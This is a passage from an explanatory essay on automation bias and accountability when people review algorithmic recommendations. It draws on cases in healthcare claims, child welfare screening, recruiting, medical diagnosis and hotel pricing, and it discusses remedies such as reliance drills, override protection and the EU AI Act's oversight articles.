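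These documents could allow something close to a test of the first claim about deference. The court noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the target, because UnitedHealth adopted the company and its algorithm together and the known targets came later. A better comparison would follow the same case managers as the target narrowed from 3% to 1%. If they requested fewer extensions for similar patients but still noted that the patients weren't ready to leave, the target would be the most likely reason.

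Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) does not expect the case to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

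### Pressure to agree with a risk score

Child welfare agencies face a similar problem, though the financial motives are less obvious. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and co-authors interviewed and observed staff at an American agency who used an algorithm's risk score to help make this decision.

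Kawakami and co-authors found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much staff relied on the score. Their reliance also depended on their views of the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, and on what they knew about a family's circumstances, which was often information the algorithm lacked. Staff also knew that the score predicted something slightly different from what they had to decide. A screener deciding whether a child is safe tonight may reasonably disagree with a score that predicts what will happen to the family over the next two years.

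Property managers who wanted full buildings may have disagreed in the same way with software that maximised revenue. The child welfare interviews suggest that pressure to agree with a score can arise even in a public agency, where nobody is trying to raise rents or cut the cost of nursing care. The interviews can't show how often staff followed a score they thought was wrong.

### Experienced workers who refused advice

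Accountability can also make people reject an algorithm. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied IT support workers at one company. The workers solved some technical problems by hand and others with a tool that listed the most likely solutions, so the researchers could compare each worker's results with and without it.

Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool. Both the least and the most experienced tended to ignore its correct advice. The novices seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognise a good suggestion. The veterans were the best equipped to spot the tool's mistakes, but they also rejected good advice.

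In interviews, the most experienced workers gave two reasons for resisting the tool's advice. They believed they understood the company's complex systems better than the tool did, though they may have been overconfident, and they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences of accepting its advice. The second reason is a form of self-protection, but it made them resist the tool, whereas fear of blame is supposed to make pricing staff follow software they doubt.

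The pricing model can fit this case if the blame figures are reversed. Suppose a worker expects blame of 10 if she applies the tool's suggestion and it breaks another system, but only 2 if she rejects a good suggestion and solves the problem more slowly by hand. If rejecting it carries no other penalty, her threshold is 2/12, or 0.17, meaning she follows the tool only when she thinks its chance of being wrong is lower than that. She would therefore reject advice she thought was 80% likely to be right.

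Whether accountability leads to deference therefore depends on which choice the employee would have to defend. A naviHealth case manager had to explain why a patient was staying longer than predicted. Before the 2011 law, releasing a low-risk defendant was the riskier choice for a Kentucky judge's reputation, but afterward she had to give a reason for requiring money bail from him. An experienced IT worker felt she would have to answer for applying a fix she hadn't devised.

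Allen and Choudhury's evidence on accountability is weaker than their evidence on performance. They varied whether people had the tool, not how much blame people would face. The veterans' two reasons for rejecting the tool's advice are also hard to separate, because someone who trusts her own judgement may also describe herself as the person responsible for the system. A researcher could test this by promising some veterans that they wouldn't be held responsible for a failure caused by the tool's advice. If those veterans still rejected the advice as often as before, confidence would be the better explanation.

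The same difficulty affects predictions about hotel staff. In the reputation models, respected managers override more because they have less to lose. The IT veterans also rejected advice more than workers with moderate experience, but said they felt more exposed to blame. A hotel whose senior managers override more than its junior ones would still need to find out which mistake its managers fear. A promise not to punish failed overrides might embolden a nervous junior manager, but it would not reassure a senior one who fears having to explain why she let the software set a bad price.

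## Whether the human check survives, and what has been tried to restore it

A company can keep paying people to review its software's prices long after the review has stopped catching errors. Suppose a hotel group's software overprices the Sunday after every conference. A revenue manager notices but accepts the price because her director dislikes overrides. The log records only her acceptance, so the team that maintains the software doesn't learn of the fault and may blame the weak Sunday bookings on bad luck. The manager learns that noticing the fault changes nothing, and after a few months she stops checking Sundays. Her acceptance rate rises, which head office takes as proof that the software is good, and it gives her more hotels to review.

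Evidence supports only parts of this sequence. Hotel logs do leave out what managers believed, and companies can't reliably find this out by asking later. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots who described their decisions in simulated flights tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

That fault reports are being lost is an inference. Nobody seems to have measured how many faults persist because staff didn't report them, and a supplier can still learn something from poor sales. Head office's mistake is also an inference, although a supplier that wants clients to accept every recommendation, as RealPage allegedly did, has little reason to correct that mistake.

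There is much better evidence that people stop looking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the researchers had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't.

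The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. They also responded correctly to more events overall than the students without it (88.67 against 83.68). An employer who saw only the totals would correctly conclude that the aid had helped, but would not see that its users had largely stopped checking the gauges.

In this experiment, people checked less because a machine did part of the work, whereas the hotel manager stops checking because her employer discourages her from acting on what she finds. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that she would stop, but no experiment has tested this prediction on people who review software.

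### Better software and less checking

A reviewer may also check less because the software has improved. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which checking takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose checking a price costs a tenth of what a correct price is worth. The reviewer then checks only if she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. If the software is wrong on 12 prices in 100 and she can't tell which, she checks them all and fixes all 12. If an upgrade reduces the errors to eight, she stops checking, and the hotel charges eight wrong prices where it previously charged none.

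Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom decided which of 44 job applicants to interview. The job needed mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had measured it, so every decision had a correct answer. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three AIs, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they were right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

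| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The figures for the AI groups combine the average without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.)

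Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI made people work harder, perhaps because it gave them a second opinion they didn't trust. Recruiters in every group opened about the same number of sections per application.

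The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer when the score also accounts for recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06).

Recruiters who reviewed the advice of the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, but they would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its recommendations. The recruiters may have paid too little attention, but they also overrode the AI far too often, and a hotel with reviewers like them would earn more by removing the review.

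Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI, but they gained less than inexperienced recruiters from the nearly perfect one. They were more willing to depart from the advice, which helped only when the advice was poor. Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI to keep its users engaged, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. This would be expensive for a hotel, because it would make nearly all prices worse to improve the manager's attention to a few.

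Whether people correct an error depends on how much effort the correction takes, as well as how hard the error is to find. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Hotels add the same kind of extra work when they ask staff for a written reason for overriding the software but not for accepting its price.

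### Making reviewers accountable

If people check too little, an employer can try holding them responsible for the outcome. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Both kinds of accountability are close to an outcome measure, and the finding doesn't suggest that a compliance measure would make people more careful.

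Other attempts have had mixed results. In Mosier and colleagues' pilot study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel responsible. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 hiring study in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help.

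The closest recent test is *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, in which Liu and Wu gave ten written cases to each of 96 practicing Chinese physicians between December 2025 and January 2026. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise it. They had read different statements about who would be responsible for errors.

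| What physicians read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (comparison group) | 59.2% | 15 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. A hotel that only tells its managers they are responsible for every price should probably expect little change. Sharing responsibility made physicians badly overconfident and may have made them less accurate (p = 0.07). Reminders at the moment of disagreement led to about one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases than in the comparison group (p = 0.004).

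Physicians who shared responsibility also agreed with the AI more than those who bore all of it. The second claim about deference predicts this, since they could pass some of the blame to the developers, but it conflicts with Aschauer's finding that managers didn't use an AI to deflect blame. Physicians who got the reminders agreed with the AI about as much as those who shared responsibility, so shared blame can't be the only cause of higher agreement. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and each group had only 24 of them. The reminders also seem to have helped physicians choose better what to adopt, without making them hold on to their first diagnosis.

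Shaw and Nave tested accountability for results more directly, through pay. They gave 450 online participants reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, and an AI chat that answered some puzzles correctly and others confidently but wrongly. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the AI, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. The paid group also rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%.

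This result supports Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, with a modern kind of AI, and it is unusual because people became better at rejecting bad advice without rejecting more good advice. However, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also received pay and feedback together, so either might explain the improvement, and only pay would be easy for a hotel to provide. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* found that more pressure to perform could make people's use of AI advice better or worse, depending on the conditions.

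### When the law requires a reviewer

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents with this requirement and argued that such policies make matters worse. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Having a reviewer still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms they would otherwise struggle to defend. When an algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer, much as the nuclear operators and pilots in Elish's cases were blamed.

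Green writes about government, but the argument applies fairly well to pricing. RealPage answered its critics partly by pointing out that its customers are free to refuse recommendations, but a tenant cannot find out whether the property manager is also free to refuse them.

Green's evidence is weakened by the fact that many of the experiments gave people little reason to check the advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the advice caused much of the bias. At Zalando, managers' better overrides raised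 profit, which also suggests that people who know their products can improve on the software's recommendations.

A defender of human oversight can therefore reply that reviewers do well if they have authority and time. The case for authority is plausible: *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) cites research in which decision-makers with little say accepted a system's output without question. It also notes that the people who must use such software rarely have a say in adopting it.

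Giving people more time may improve checking less than its advocates hope. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had as long as they liked. The time limit made people less accurate, but those who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). People with unlimited time mostly didn't use it to check the AI's answers. A revenue manager with 1,080 prices to review needs both more time and a reason to spend it checking them.

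Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. A hotel group could adopt the first step by testing whether its managers' overrides improve prices before relying on them as a safeguard.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes the approach that Green criticises, but requires more than a person's presence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

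An employee can understand the software, know about automation bias and have the authority to override, yet still defer despite her doubts. Neither article addresses how an override affects her bonus, or protects her if a reasonable override fails. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* raises a similar concern that European psychiatrists may defer more to an AI's output if they fear having to defend a different decision, though direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

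Article 14 doesn't apply to most pricing software. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of sensitive uses includes setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance but not for hotel rooms, clothes or rented flats. The list also includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so an AI system that a hotel used to appraise its revenue managers might count as high-risk, though a spreadsheet that counted their overrides almost certainly wouldn't.

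### What a company could change

The simplest way to record a manager's doubts is to have her enter her own price before she sees the software's. If she types $180 and then accepts $230, the log shows the disagreement. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a test of this kind of delay, in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when it came later and only in some cases, such as when it contradicted their own answer. They also ignored correct advice more often. A hotel could limit this problem by asking for a first price only on a sample of dates, and by keeping those prices out of appraisals so that managers have no reason to guess the software's recommendation.

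Scoring overrides by their results has the best experimental support, because it reduced bad overrides in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Zara's managers also overrode less once they could compare their revenue with the previous year's. But the results of overrides are hard to measure. A hotel could copy Zalando's experiment and randomly block some overrides, but if four in five of its managers' overrides are right, blocking 20 would stop about 16 good ones and only four bad ones.

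The results would also be very noisy. If revenue on similar nights typically varies by $1,000 and an override adds $100 on average, the hotel's estimate from 200 blocked and 200 allowed overrides would typically be off by about $100, as much as the gain itself. A chain could pool data from its hotels to learn whether overrides help in general. But it could not fairly score one manager this way, and a score for the whole chain would give her little reason to take a risk.

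Hotels could also ask employees to explain some of the recommendations they accept. This would remove part of the imbalance that makes overriding the harder choice, but nobody seems to have tested it. At ten minutes per note, explaining 1,000 acceptances would take an impractical 167 hours, while explaining one in 50 of them would take just over three hours.

Requiring reasons for a small sample of acceptances would barely change a manager's incentives. In the pricing model, a burden on accepting is subtracted from the burden on overriding. With A at 2, O at 10 and c at 2, the override threshold is 1.00. If every acceptance also carried a burden of 2, the threshold would fall to 10/12, or 0.83. If only one in ten did, it would fall to 0.98. Sampling would therefore cause few bad overrides, but any benefit would have to come from making the manager think. She could satisfy the rule without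 doing so by writing "agree with forecast" each time. Liu and Wu's reminders worked at the point of disagreement, so a hotel might do better to ask for reasons when a manager accepts a price far from the one she entered first.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations insert mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff recognise them. *The extended hollowed mind* similarly suggests measuring how often people correct planted errors and how long they spend checking. A hotel, for example, could have its pricing software recommend $90 for a room that always sells at $200, then withdraw the price before any guest could book it.

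Experiments leave little doubt that planted errors can expose poor checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they thought was a new AI product. Its suggestions were correct on the first ten scans and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. But the study covered only a single session and did not test a remedy. Hunter and colleagues' drills remain a proposal, and it is unknown whether regular drills would make staff check better.

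Drills could also make staff too suspicious. If they led a manager to change an extra 2% of 900 correct prices, she would spoil 18, so the drills would be worthwhile only if they helped her catch more than 18 real errors of similar size. It may also be unclear why a manager failed a drill. She may not have noticed the $90 price, or she may have noticed it but been afraid to change it. Retraining her to spot errors would not help in the second case.

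The remedy aimed most directly at fear of blame is to protect employees whose reasonable overrides turn out badly. A supervisor would judge a manager's override by the note she wrote at the time and ignore a resulting $2,000 loss. Nobody appears to have tested this with pricing staff or any other users of an algorithm. Aschauer and colleagues tested the reverse, by excusing managers who left a forecast unchanged.

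In the pricing model, protection lowers O. If A is 2 and nothing else penalises overrides, cutting O from 10 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.50. In the earlier example of 1,000 prices, that change fixed 35 more wrong prices and spoiled 15 more right ones, which is worthwhile if the errors are of similar size. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because it would reduce both O and the threshold to zero and give her a reason to change any price she doubted even slightly. The protection therefore has to depend on the quality of her reasons, and someone has to spend time judging them.

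Protection also fails if the company keeps its compliance measure. With A at 2, O at zero and c at 2, the threshold is 2/2, or 1.00, the same as before she was promised protection. A hotel that wants its managers to act on their doubts would first have to stop counting overrides against them.

A trial now under way may show which kinds of accountability matter. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand with an AI's help, telling some that they are responsible for the AI's errors and others that a separate analytics team is. A second experiment of the same size will test separately the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. Participants who receive advice make their own forecast before seeing the AI's, so the researchers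 can measure how far each person moves from that first forecast. The trial is due to end in December 2027.
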